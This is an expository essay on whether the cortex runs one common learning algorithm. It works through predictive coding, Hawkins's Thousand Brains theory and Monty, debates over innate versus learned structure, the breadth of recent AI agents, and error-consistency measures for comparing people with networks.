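A single unit is enough to show the arithmetic. Let *u* be the input, *x* the unit's estimate of what caused it, *w* the weight of the connection that turns the estimate into a prediction, and *m* the value that the area above expects *x* to have. There are two errors, one for the input and one for the estimate:

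*e*₁ = *u* − *wx*

*e*₂ = *x* − *m*

The network tries to make both small. It weights each by a confidence, *p*₁ or *p*₂, so the quantity it reduces is

*F* = ½(*p*₁*e*₁² + *p*₂*e*₂²)

The unit's activity changes first, in whichever direction lowers *F*:

τ d*x*/d*t* = *p*₁*we*₁ − *p*₂*e*₂

Once the activity has settled, the connection changes a little in the direction that lowers *F* further, at a learning rate η:

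Δ*w* = η*p*₁*e*₁*x*

Suppose the input is 3, the weight is 1, the expectation from above is 1, and both confidences are 1. If *x* starts at 1, it matches the expectation but its prediction misses the input by 2, so *x* rises. This shrinks the input error and increases the error against the expectation until they balance at *x* = 2, where each is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight then increases by 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2. If the same input arrives again, *x* settles at about 1.89, the prediction is about 2.26, and the input error is about 0.74, down from 1.

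The value the unit settles at depends on the two confidences. If confidence in the input were three times confidence in the expectation, the unit would settle at 2.5. If the ratio were reversed, it would settle at 1.5. A lower *p*₁ would move the unit closer to the expectation, much as someone crossing a dark bedroom relies heavily on memory of where the furniture is.

A real network has many units in each area and many stacked areas, but the same two rules apply at every level. This is why the idea appeals to people who think the cortex is uniform. The learning rule is also Hebbian in form, since it uses only the error at one end of a connection and the activity at the other.

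In 2012 André Bastos and colleagues proposed in *Neuron* that cells in the upper layers of the cortex, two and three, compute errors and send them up to the next area, while cells in the deep layers, five and six, hold the estimates and send predictions down. Bastos and colleagues also linked errors to fast rhythms and predictions to slow ones, so it matters whether the layered pattern of oscillations that Mendoza-Halliday and colleagues reported is universal.

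The evidence from recordings is mixed. Rao and Ballard trained their model on patches of natural scenes and found that some error units responded strongly to a short bar and weakly to a longer one, as many cells in V1 do. This happens in the model because edges in natural scenes usually continue, so the higher level predicts a long line well and leaves little error. But neighbouring cells that inhibit one another could produce the same effect without any prediction.

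An experiment by Georg Keller, Tobias Bonhoeffer and Mark Hübener (2012) is harder to explain that way. They had mice run through a virtual corridor whose walls moved past at the animal's running speed, and occasionally they briefly froze the walls. Some upper-layer cells in the visual cortex fired most strongly during the freeze, when the mouse's running should have made the scene move but did not.

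Some of the evidence against predictive coding comes from Bastos himself. In work released in 2024, Jacob Westerberg, Bastos and colleagues recorded brain activity in mice and monkeys that had become used to seeing three identical images followed by a different one. The animals therefore expected the change, and the surprise was an occasional fourth repeat. If sensory areas send on only what higher areas failed to predict, the expected change should cause little activity and the surprising repeat a lot. But cells in the sensory areas still responded strongly to the change, as they would if they had merely become less responsive to the repeated image, and a response to the surprising repeat appeared mainly in higher areas.

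Some cells in the sensory cortex seem to signal errors, especially when the prediction comes from the animal's own movement, but it's doubtful that every area mainly sends errors forward. If every area did, and the two rules above held everywhere, predictive coding would count as the common algorithm with little dispute, because it specifies how both activity and connections change. The confidences and the number of levels would be settings of that algorithm.

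### Is it backpropagation by another route?

Few neuroscientists think the brain literally uses backpropagation. Among other problems, backpropagation needs error signals to travel backwards through connections with exactly the same strengths as the forward ones, and it alternates between forward and backward phases, which has no obvious counterpart in living tissue. Predictive coding is a possible substitute because its errors are already available at the connections they adjust.

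The two can be compared by turning the network round so that the input predicts the output. Suppose an input of 1 passes through two connections in a row, each with a weight of 1, so that the middle unit and the output are both 1, and the correct output is 3. Backpropagation finds an output error of 2, carries it back through the second connection, and changes both weights in proportion to 2. Predictive coding holds the output at 3 and lets the middle unit settle at 2, halfway between what the input predicts and what the output requires, with an error of 1 on each side. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error times the activity feeding it, which is 1 × 1 for the first and 1 × 2 for the second. Predictive coding therefore changes the second weight twice as much as the first, whereas backpropagation changes both equally.

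Now let the correct output be 1.1. Backpropagation changes both weights in proportion to 0.1. Under predictive coding, the middle unit settles at 1.05 and the weights change in proportion to 0.05 and 0.0525. These changes are about half the size of backpropagation's, which a larger learning rate would make up for, and they differ from each other by 5 per cent.

In general, once activity has settled, each error equals the next error along multiplied by the connection between them and by the slope of the unit's response. Backpropagation uses the same formula, but with the activities from the original forward pass instead of the settled ones. The two methods therefore agree closely when settling barely changes the activities, which happens when the errors are small or the network holds the output only loosely to its target. James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz published an approximation of this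 kind in 2017. Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley later extended it to networks of any layout.

Predictive coding still needs the downward and upward connections to match, but a local rule can make them match because the same error and activity are available to both. The practical drawback is that the network's activity has to settle on each example before the network can learn from it. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* reports training networks of more than 100 layers with little tuning, though only on simple tasks.

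The more closely predictive coding approximates backpropagation, the less reason there is to expect networks trained with it to learn different strategies from existing ones. Any more human-like generalisation would have to come from something other than the learning rule, such as the wiring or the training experience.

### Searching for causes

Predictive coding is one version of a broader view, dating to Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century, that perceiving means working out what in the world would best explain the signals from the senses. Researchers call this analysis by synthesis. On this view, the cortex holds many models of how things look, sound and behave, tries them singly and in combination, and keeps whichever accounts for the input. *How uniform is the neocortex?* gives the example of pictures that look like meaningless blotches until the viewer learns what they show.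 The scene then becomes obvious, although the input is the same, because the viewer now has an explanation for it.

In its ideal form the search follows Bayes' rule:

P(cause | input) ∝ P(input | cause) × P(cause)

With suitable lighting, the hollow back of a mask viewed straight on can produce the same image as an ordinary face. Both explain the image equally well, so their relative probability depends on how common each is. If 999 faces in 1,000 stick out, Bayes' rule gives odds of 999 to 1 for the ordinary face. People do see a hollow mask as a normal face, even when they know it is hollow.

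Predictive coding searches in a limited way because it settles on one estimate. If the input is 4 and the model predicts the square of *x*, then 2 and −2 explain the input equally well, and the network's activity will settle on whichever is nearer to its starting point. A fuller search would keep both answers rather than average them, since their average is 0, and 0 squared is not 4. A drawing of a wire cube seems to flip between two orientations, which suggests that people's brains can keep more than one explanation available, though they see only one at a time.

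Dileep George, a former colleague of Hawkins, and his collaborators built a vision system along these lines. In 2017 they reported that it could read the distorted letters of text CAPTCHAs after training on far fewer examples than conventional networks needed. This is evidence that the approach can learn efficiently, but testing whether the cortex uses it is much harder, because a theorist can usually find some set of prior beliefs that makes whatever people perceive look like the best explanation.

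A scene with 20 features, each with two possible causes, has over a million combined explanations. No brain can check them all, so it must take shortcuts, and those shortcuts are the algorithm. Even if the view proved correct, it would describe the cortex only at Marr's computational level, and an engineer would still not know which steps to implement.

### Remembering what comes next

Most people can continue a familiar tune from a few notes, but they can't easily sing it backwards. We would expect this if the brain stored the tune as a chain in which each element triggers the next. But a simple chain becomes ambiguous when two tunes share a phrase. If one goes A-B-C-D and another goes X-B-C-Y, C alone does not determine what follows.

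Jeff Hawkins and his company Numenta worked out a solution in a model called Hierarchical Temporal Memory. Every element has several cells that respond to it. In the sequences ABCD and XBCY, one cell for B fires when B follows A, and another fires when B follows X. Each B cell primes a different cell for C, and one of these primes D while the other primes Y. A primed cell fires slightly sooner than its neighbours and inhibits them, so only the cell for the right context becomes active. If no cell was primed, they all fire together, which marks the element as unexpected. The learning rule strengthens the connections from cells that were active a moment earlier to the cell that has just fired. George's version, the cloned hidden Markov model, expresses the same idea mathematically, without neurons.

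The capacity is large because an element normally activates many columns at once. If it activates 20 columns and each column has four cells, the same element can appear in 4²⁰ (about a trillion) distinguishable contexts.

Younes Bouhadjar and colleagues rebuilt the model in 2022 with spiking neurons. They found that the network learns a sequence only if the gap between elements matches how long a cell stays primed, a restriction that Bose (2026) highlights in *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference*. People can recognise a tune played at half speed, so a cortex that works this way would need another mechanism to handle changes of tempo.

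Jeffrey Gavornik and Mark Bear (2014) found something like sequence memory in mice. After the mice had seen the same four images in the same order for several days, their primary visual cortex responded more strongly to that order than to others, and it responded at the right moment even when the experimenters left one image out. But Peter Finnie, Robert Komorowski and Bear reported in 2021 that damage to the hippocampus badly impaired this learning, although the visual cortex could still become familiar with a single repeated image. The memory seems to depend on the hippocampus, an older structure, as well as the cortex, so a machine with only a cortex-like part might lack it.

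Even if every cortical area stores sequences, sequence memory is probably only part of the common algorithm. It explains how an area predicts what comes next. It doesn't explain how a person recognises a mug from an angle they have never seen, because the order in which the parts appear depends on how the eye or hand moves.

### A thousand models of a mug

Hawkins's later proposal, the Thousand Brains theory, addresses that problem. Hawkins holds that every column learns complete objects by itself, as a fingertip can learn the shape of a mug by moving over it. In the traditional picture, low areas of the visual system detect edges, higher ones combine edges into shapes, and only the top recognises whole objects. To learn an object by itself, a column needs a reference frame, a set of coordinates fixed to the object, to record what it sensed where. The brain would then contain thousands of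 models of a mug, each in a different column for sight or touch, and the columns would vote on what the object is.

In *The Thousand Brains Project*, Hawkins's group described a way to build this in software (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024). The system consists of learning modules, each modelled on a column, that exchange messages in one common format. The group's open-source program, called Monty after Mountcastle, receives one small patch of an object at a time from a simulated depth camera.

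Suppose the sensor touches a mug's rim and then moves 4 centimetres to the right. If the mug is upright, the new point is further round the rim, but if the mug is lying on its side, the new point might be 4 centimetres down the wall. Monty keeps many hypotheses, each specifying an object, its orientation and the sensor's place on it. After every movement, Monty works out where the sensor would now be under each hypothesis. It then compares the surface it senses with the surface it stored at that place, and raises or lowers the hypothesis's score. The correct hypothesis soon scores highest, because the surfaces stored for the others keep failing to match.

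Monty can get its first guesses at an object's orientation from a single patch. It compares the patch's tilt in the room with the tilt of each stored patch on its object, and calculates the rotation that would turn one into the other. It can do this without having seen the object in that position before.

When modules vote, each adjusts its hypotheses for the distance between its sensor and the others'. If one finger may be on the rim, a second finger 8 centimetres below it should be on the wall or handle. Two modules that both sense something mug-like support each other only if their hypotheses fit the same mug in the same position.

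In *Thousand-Brains Systems*, Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) trained Monty on 77 simulated household objects, each in 14 orientations, and then tested whether it could identify them. It identified 98.6 per cent in the orientations it had learned and 93.0 per cent in random new ones, where its estimate of the orientation was typically off by 4.5 degrees. Accuracy fell to 88.1 per cent when they also added noise to the sensors, and to 73.1 per cent when they then made every object the same intense blue, which Monty had never encountered.

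Monty also learned quickly. After one view of each object, it identified about half of them in new orientations, against about 30 per cent for a vision transformer (a standard image-recognition network) trained only on the same objects, and 1.3 per cent by chance. After eight views Monty reached 88 per cent. A transformer already trained on 14 million photographs learned to name the objects about as fast, but was far worse at judging their orientation. When the objects came one at a time, the transformer forgot the earlier ones while Monty mostly kept them, because learning a new object does not change what it has stored about the others.

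These are good results on a narrow test, and the design helped a great deal. Leadholm and colleagues told Monty the name and orientation of every object during learning, and they programmed in the geometric calculations that let it cope with new orientations. Its reliance on shape is partly built in too. A patch tilted the wrong way counts against a hypothesis, but a wrong colour does not, a choice they say they modelled on human behaviour. Monty's success with blue mugs therefore isn't independent evidence that columns produce a human-like preference for shape.

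Monty's results are weaker outside the simulator. The Thousand Brains Project's *Benchmark Experiments* page reports a test in which Monty learned 12 objects from three-dimensional scans and then had to recognise them in single images from a tablet's camera. It identified 73 per cent under ordinary conditions, 44 per cent in bright light, 40 per cent with a hand partly covering the object and 35 per cent in dim light. A person would hardly notice most of these changes. Part of the drop comes from the test, which fixes the viewpoint and so removes Monty's main advantage. Another part comes from the step that estimates the tilt of a surface, which works poorly with noisy depth readings.

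The same page reports that, without labels, Monty was right 83 per cent of the time on ten distinct objects after its first pass, or 68 per cent with noise. On ten similar objects it scored 87 per cent, but only because each of its models had merged 2.6 objects on average and the scoring accepted any of those objects as correct.

Objects made of other objects are a further difficulty. *Omniglot* is a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, and the Thousand Brains Project's *Evaluate on Omniglot Dataset* reports that Monty's generalisation on it "is not great", because Monty stores each letter as one rigid shape. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (2025) proposes a solution in which one column recognises a logo while a second column, attending to the same spot, recognises the cup it is printed on and learns, place by place, that the logo belongs there. The project's *Make Dataset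 to Test Compositional Objects* describes a first set of cups and bowls with logos for testing this, and the project's quarterly review *2026/04* (2026) lists improvements to this part of the system.

Bose objects that Monty ignores the order in which it senses an object's features. In his example, a sensor that passes from smooth to curved to sharp ends up with the same total as one that goes the other way. He proposes neurons that fire in order of strength. On made-up objects with the same features in different arrangements, his method scored 100 per cent and simple addition scored 51.2 per cent, about chance. But Monty doesn't simply add features up. It also records where each one is, as Bose partly acknowledges, and that is enough to tell the arrangements apart. Ignoring the direction a finger travelled may even help in recognising a mug. Bose has not yet tested his method on Monty's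 own benchmark.

Some anatomical evidence supports the theory as an account of the cortex. Leadholm and colleagues point to studies that find connections to motor structures in seemingly every cortical region, which fits the idea that each column senses and moves. The best evidence for reference frames comes from grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves around, providing a kind of coordinate system. They are best known from the entorhinal cortex, at the edge of the neocortex, though Xiaoyang Long and Sheng-Jia Zhang reported similar cells in the touch area of rats in 2021. Those cells tracked where the rat was in a room, but the theory requires cells in ordinary sensory columns that track where a fingertip or a patch of retina is on an object, whichever way the object is turned. It also requires such cells in areas for language and planning, where it is unclear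 what the object or the movement would be.

If experimenters found such cells throughout the cortex, the Thousand Brains theory would be a stronger candidate than predictive coding for the common algorithm, since it describes a complete module that recognises things, directs movement and learns. The theory would also have to be reconciled with the evidence that columns are not a standard unit, or be shown to work without sharp boundaries between them. Monty can't settle whether the cortex works this way, because Leadholm and colleagues did not try to make its workings biologically realistic, and a program can recognise mugs by a method that no brain uses.

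## Why would a brain-like system generalise to many tasks?

Suppose engineers worked out the cortex's algorithm, whichever candidate it turned out to be, and ran it in a machine. The usual argument that the machine could then learn whatever people can learn has three premises:

1. One learning procedure gives people their wide range of abilities.
2. The range comes from that procedure and not from knowledge or skills that people have at birth.
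3. Engineers can design a system that copies whatever matters in the procedure.

If all three are true, the system should be able to learn as many kinds of task as people do, provided it has enough to learn from.

The premises don't show that the system would also extend what it has learned to new cases as people do, though some people draw that conclusion. Many people would hesitate to eat a chocolate shaped like a large spider, even though they know it's chocolate. A machine with an exact copy of the cortical procedure might not hesitate, because it has no mouth and has never felt disgust or come across a spider.

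To behave like a person here, the machine would need experience like a person's. It would probably also need a similar body and similar innate drives, because those largely determine what experience a learner gets. A child learns about cups by grabbing them, dropping them and drinking from them. A baby who likes looking at faces gets far more practice with faces than with door handles. The networks that scientists usually compare with brains have had nothing like this. *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* describes them as "disembodied passive consumers of data".

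### The argument from Go

In January 2016 Google DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion five games to nil. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, responded on Facebook that strong human players choose their moves largely by intuition, which he attributed to a cortical algorithm that generalises well. AlphaGo's networks could match the best earlier programs without looking ahead, and a single network design had already learned many old computer games. Yudkowsky thought AI might be getting close to algorithms that "generalize well" in the way the cortical one does. *How uniform is the neocortex?* quotes this remark as a sign that general AI could be near.

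"Generalise" has two meanings here. AlphaGo coped with Go positions it had never seen, but it could only play Go. With the computer games, one design learned many tasks, but each game had a fresh network, so nothing carried over from one to the next. Neither result showed a machine generalising the way humans do. Two months later, AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of an excellent move that astonished human experts. Its own network, after training on human games, had given that move a probability of about one in 10,000.

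Alex Zhu's *How uniform is the neocortex?* makes a more careful version of the argument. Zhu had assumed that recognising images, speaking and playing Go relied on quite different and possibly very complex processes, and was surprised when one method, training a network on a great deal of data by gradient descent, matched or beat people at all three. Go was the most surprising, because a good judgment about a position reflects long-term strategy and can change completely if a single stone is in a different place.

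AlphaGo also simulated future moves, which makes it a poor test of intuition, so Zhu points to a later version, AlphaGo Zero. Without simulation, AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055, against 3,144 for the program that beat the European champion. Under the standard rating formula, that 89-point gap means the network would win about 37 per cent of games between them.

Zhu argues that the existence of general learning algorithms makes it likelier that the cortex has one, but doesn't claim that the cortex works like these networks. The strength of this argument depends on whether a network's "intuition" resembles a person's, and Zhu admits that the two may differ in kind.

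### One learner or a crowd of modules

The longest case for a general learner is Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). He contrasts it with a view from evolutionary psychology, which he associates with Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, that the mind is a "crowded zoo" of programs, each evolved to solve a particular problem, such as recognising faces, finding food or choosing a mate. If they are right, people can do many things because they have many parts, and an engineer who copied one learning procedure would reproduce very little of what people can do.

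Cannell thinks people learn nearly all of these programs. In his account, a universal learning machine starts with a prior (a preference for some programs over others before seeing any evidence), a way of scoring outcomes, and a procedure that keeps revising the machine's program to score better. The prior could contain any amount of inborn knowledge, so the claim is only interesting if the prior is small. Cannell argues that it is, because the genome has limited room and evolution finds short code more easily than long code, though he concedes that these factors are hard to quantify. He takes the success of deep learning as evidence that the ideal amount of built-in information is "just a little".

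He even says that 99.999 per cent of the adult mind, measured as information, comes from culture. But the amount of information is a poor guide to its influence. A liking for sweet food or human company takes very little information to specify, yet it can affect most of what a person later learns.

Cannell also thinks that training data determines almost everything about the result. He writes that a universal learner in a dolphin's body would come to rely on echolocation, while one that grew up in the real world in something like a human body would develop something like a human mind. This supports the claim that a brain-like system could learn many tasks, but weakens the stronger conclusion that it would generalise like a person. The more general a learning procedure is, the less it determines how the learner will treat a new case, and the more that depends on the learner's experience.

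Cannell expects general AI to develop human-like minds by default, because it will run similar learning algorithms over "the same general dataset" as people do. That may be roughly right for vision, since cameras and eyes record the same world. It's much less convincing for a system that learns mainly from text, because reading about childhood doesn't give it the experiences a child learns from.

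### Learning from scratch

Steven Byrnes makes the claim about innate content more precise in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, a chapter of his series on brain-like AGI that he revised in January 2026. He says a part of the brain learns from scratch if its output is initially no more useful to the animal than chance, and becomes useful only through learning during the animal's life. A network with random initial connection strengths fits this definition, and an empty flash drive fits it trivially. Byrnes hypothesises that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, including the cortex, the cerebellum (a large structure at the back of the brain) and the striatum (the main input stage of the basal ganglia). The brainstem and the hypothalamus do not learn from scratch, and they work from birth.

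He distinguishes this from the idea of a blank slate. Genes still supply the rules by which connections change, the rules that turn current input into output, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each area learns. The cortex doesn't have to be uniform either. He says 50,000 patches of cortex could run 50,000 different learning algorithms and all still learn from scratch. But he thinks a uniform cortex would have to learn from scratch, because if every area runs much the same algorithm and yet one handles speech and another handles vision, the areas must have learned to be different.

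Learning from scratch is also compatible with instinct. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song sounds right but has no instructions for singing one. A learning system could learn to sing one by trial and error, and every bird of the species would end up with the same song. An observer would rightly call the song innate, even though the part of the brain that learned it began with no useful content.

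Byrnes's most specific evidence concerns pattern separation, in which a layer of many tiny cells mixes incoming signals in many combinations. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion of these cells, more than half the neurons in the brain, and many areas of the neocortex have them in layer four. Byrnes argues that the mixing is random at a small scale. Genetically identical fruit flies, for instance, have different connections in the corresponding part of their brains. If the mixing is random, evolution can't have fixed in advance what any particular cell will signal, so whatever receives those signals must learn to use them. This is a good argument where the mixing really is random, but Byrnes only infers that it is in the human brain, and he says he can't be sure.

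Byrnes is confident in the hypothesis mainly because he has assumed it for years while trying to explain other facts about the mind, and has kept finding explanations he likes. This is weaker support than he thinks, since an ingenious theorist can find appealing explanations within many frameworks.

### What animals can do at birth

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) argues nearly the opposite, that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning of any kind. A colt walks within hours of birth, a squirrel jumps between trees within months, and a spider can hunt as soon as it hatches. Some closely related species of deer mouse dig burrows of different length and complexity, and mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents.

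Evolution has reason to favour abilities that are present at birth. If one species performs at 98 per cent of its adult level from birth and a rival starts at 50 per cent and takes a month to reach 98, more of the first species will survive to breed. Learning is worth the delay only if it leads to better performance in the end, or if the world changes too fast for genes to adapt.

The genome can't simply contain a finished brain, however. It has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, which gives at most 6 × 10⁹ bits. Zador puts the human brain at 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. To specify where one connection ends means picking one neuron out of 10¹¹, which takes

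log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits

so a full wiring list would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Genes must therefore encode rules for growing the wiring. Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck, and he suspects that it is useful, because rules that have to be short tend to be generic and so are more likely to work in new situations. He gives the similar wiring of visual and auditory cortex as an example, which means that his argument against pure learning also contains some support for a common cortical procedure.

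Several of Zador's best cases are weak evidence about the cortex. Spiders don't have one. A colt's first steps may depend mostly on the brainstem and spinal cord, and the deer mice might inherit a preference for a certain kind of tunnel and then learn how to produce it, like Byrnes's bird. Byrnes complains that Zador treats the brain as a single thing and never considers that the cortex might learn far more or less than the brainstem. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who claim that the cortex has no control over a baby's eyes, face, head and limbs at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond.

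Faces are a harder case for Byrnes. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see one, and primates have a cortical area that responds selectively to them. People who lose that area to injury have lasting trouble with faces. The injuries don't show whether the ability is inborn, because damage to tissue also destroys what it has learned, as Cannell replied to a reader who raised the same point. The monkeys' preference is better evidence. John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed in 1991 that a crude mechanism beneath the cortex turns a newborn's gaze towards faces, and that the cortex then learns from what it sees. If so, both sides are partly right about faces, because the tendency to look at them is inborn but the ability to recognise particular people is learned.

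Zador calls the inborn circuitry a "scaffolding" that experience fills in, which Byrnes could accept as wiring and settings. Their real disagreement is about whether any part of the cortex produces useful output before it has learned anything. Experiments could test this, but it is difficult because even a three-month-old has had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn, and some learning may begin in the womb.

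The answer affects what engineers would have to build into the machine. If Byrnes is right about the cortex, copying its learning procedure would be enough for a range of skills, although the machine would still lack the drives and reflexes that the rest of the brain supplies. If Zador is right, the machine would also need a good deal of evolved structure, or a lot of extra training to make up for not having it.

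### Learning a lot from a little

People seem to need much less data than machines do. Zador mentions a system that learned to answer questions about images from more than 10 million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every second, 12 hours a day, for nearly eight months to get as many. One explanation is that evolution did part of the learning in advance, as a commenter on Cannell's essay concluded in 2015. Another is that the cortex has a better learning procedure than any that engineers have built.

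Skills too recent for evolution to have prepared us for help distinguish the two explanations. Byrnes thinks a complicated collection of special-purpose tricks could never have invented quantum mechanics, which resembles nothing our ancestors had to deal with. He thinks a simple procedure built on broad regularities, such as things often being composed of other things, conceivably could have. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, argues along similar lines. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 25 November 2025, he said that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people". According to Ojha's summary in *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, Sutskever reasons that evolution may explain how well people see and move, but not how quickly they learn mathematics, programming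 or driving.

This supports the premise that the procedure matters more than innate content, but less strongly than it appears to. A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours has already spent 16 years learning to see, control their body and guess what other people will do next. Mathematics may draw on abilities that did evolve, such as a sense of space or quantity. A fair comparison would need a machine with the same 16 years of experience, and no such machine exists.

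Improvements in AI may also be shrinking the advantage. By the summer of 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 easily led other models on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a system learns to navigate unfamiliar interactive environments. Such a model has already trained on far more text than any person could read, so the result shows that it can learn quickly once trained, not that it needed little data to reach that point.

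### How general are people?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that human intelligence is specialised, not general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in public that brains are "extremely general". The Decoder reports the exchange in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*.

Both men can appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no learner does well on every conceivable problem. For example, a learner that expects patterns to repeat would fail in a world where whatever happened last time was the least likely thing to happen next. Hassabis accepts that every practical system must specialise to some extent. He means that the architecture could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. That is a claim about an idealised machine, and we can infer little from it about how many things a person can learn in 70 years.

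The argument for brain-like AI requires only that people's range of abilities come from one procedure, not that people be general in Hassabis's sense. The reader who objected to Cannell suggested that the brain might have a general learner that serves as an inefficient fallback when specialised modules fail. That could describe a blind person reading Braille with the visual cortex. It's less plausible for ordinary reading, driving or algebra, because these never had a specialised module to fail and skills like them make up most of what people do at school and work.

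### Breadth without a cortex

AI systems have been acquiring a wide range of abilities by different means than people. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) measured how much paid freelance work AI agents could do. They collected 240 projects in 23 categories, including game development, architecture, product design and data analysis, mostly by buying past work from freelancers. Each project included the client's brief, the files needed to do it and the professional's finished work. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours.

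Human judges compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and the results table on the company's page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists its pass rate as 41.3 per cent. The same table lists 21.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, and 20.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

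Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that required contact with a client, and jobs that are hard to assess straight away, so the index doesn't cover all paid work. But the standard is high, because an agent has to match a specialist's work in each field, and no single freelancer could do that either.

Fable 5.2's abilities extend beyond office work. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it scored 64.9 per cent, up from 27.6 for the previous model. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots, and that it was also skilled at tasks it had not been explicitly trained for. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and put the proof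 of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours.

These models have a wide range of abilities even though nobody designed them after the cortex, so that range does not require a brain-like design. This refutes Zador's closing claim that only a machine structured like a brain could match what people demand of an intelligent machine, at least for the large share of those demands that involve a computer. It also supports the idea that one learning procedure can produce many skills. A brain-like system might still turn out to be just as broad, but this removes one of the main reasons for building one.

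Two points could weaken this conclusion. First, artificial neural networks borrowed their basic units and some later ideas from neuroscience, so they may already share with the cortex whatever matters for generalising. But if such a loose resemblance is enough, engineers don't need to copy anything more. Second, these models learned from a vast amount of text that people wrote, so they may owe some of their breadth to human brains. A brain-like system would presumably learn from human culture too, as children do.

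A total score can't test the remaining claim, which is about the pattern of success and failure. Two systems that each complete 41 per cent of projects might fail on different ones, and neither would necessarily fail on those a junior freelancer would find hard. In April 2025 the management scholar Ethan Mollick used the phrase "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025) for systems that are superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others. He added that it often takes human expertise to find out which are which. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Mollick was still using the phrase for Fable 5.2.

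*A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* gives a small example of a human pattern that doesn't come with breadth. People tend to group objects shaped like animals with real animals, so a cow-shaped mug seems a little more like a cow than a mug should. In that study, only one of the networks tested shared this bias. The researchers had deliberately trained it to treat the two groups alike, and it extended the bias to objects it had not seen before. An ordinary network can evidently learn a human way of generalising without being made more like the cortex, but in this case the researchers had to know about the bias before they could train it in.

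## How can behaviour show whether a machine sees as people do?

To test whether a machine generalises like a person, researchers have to compare their answers picture by picture, because equal accuracy doesn't mean they make the same mistakes. If a person and a network each name 80 out of 100 blurred photographs correctly, they may have failed on the same 20 or on two separate sets of 20. If the sets are separate, there are 40 photographs that only one of them could name, which would be odd if both relied on the same features.

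The pictures also have to be difficult. On ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection on which many vision networks train, people and networks both score about 96 per cent, so there are too few mistakes to compare. Experimenters therefore blur the photographs, add noise or reduce them to outlines until both people and networks make mistakes fairly often.

Even if a machine's responses matched people's perfectly, it might still see in a different way. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) gives the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two programs that put any list into the same order by different steps, so no one could tell from the sorted lists alone which program had produced them. Systems with the same strategy should make similar mistakes, but similar mistakes don't prove that the strategy is the same. Behavioural tests are therefore better at showing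 that a machine doesn't see as people do than at showing that it does.

### Counting shared mistakes

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann measure error consistency with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that psychologists already used for agreement between two raters. It depends only on whether each observer got each item right. If two observers have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, they will still agree (both right or both wrong) on a predictable share of items:

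expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Kappa measures how far the real agreement exceeds this, as a fraction of the most it could exceed it by:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means the two observers agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same items. A negative score means they share fewer mistakes than expected by chance.

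Suppose a person correctly names 90 of 100 photographs and a network correctly names 80. By chance, they would both be right or both be wrong on a 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 share of the photographs. If they actually agree on 84 photographs, κ is (0.84 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or 0.38, and they both fail on seven photographs, compared with the two expected by chance.

| Photographs both get wrong | Observed agreement | Error consistency |
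|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The bottom row shows the highest κ this pair can reach. The person made only ten mistakes, so the network's other ten must be on photographs the person got right. A κ of 0.38 is more than half of that maximum.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied the score to an earlier experiment in which ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. The pictures included line drawings, black silhouettes and images with the shape of one object and the texture of another. Sixteen convolutional networks classified the same pictures. People agreed with one another well beyond chance, and the networks agreed with one another even more, whatever their architecture. But agreement between networks and people was close to chance on the line drawings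 and the mixed images. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that some researchers considered the best model of the visual pathway in monkeys, made much the same mistakes as ResNet-50, a standard network.

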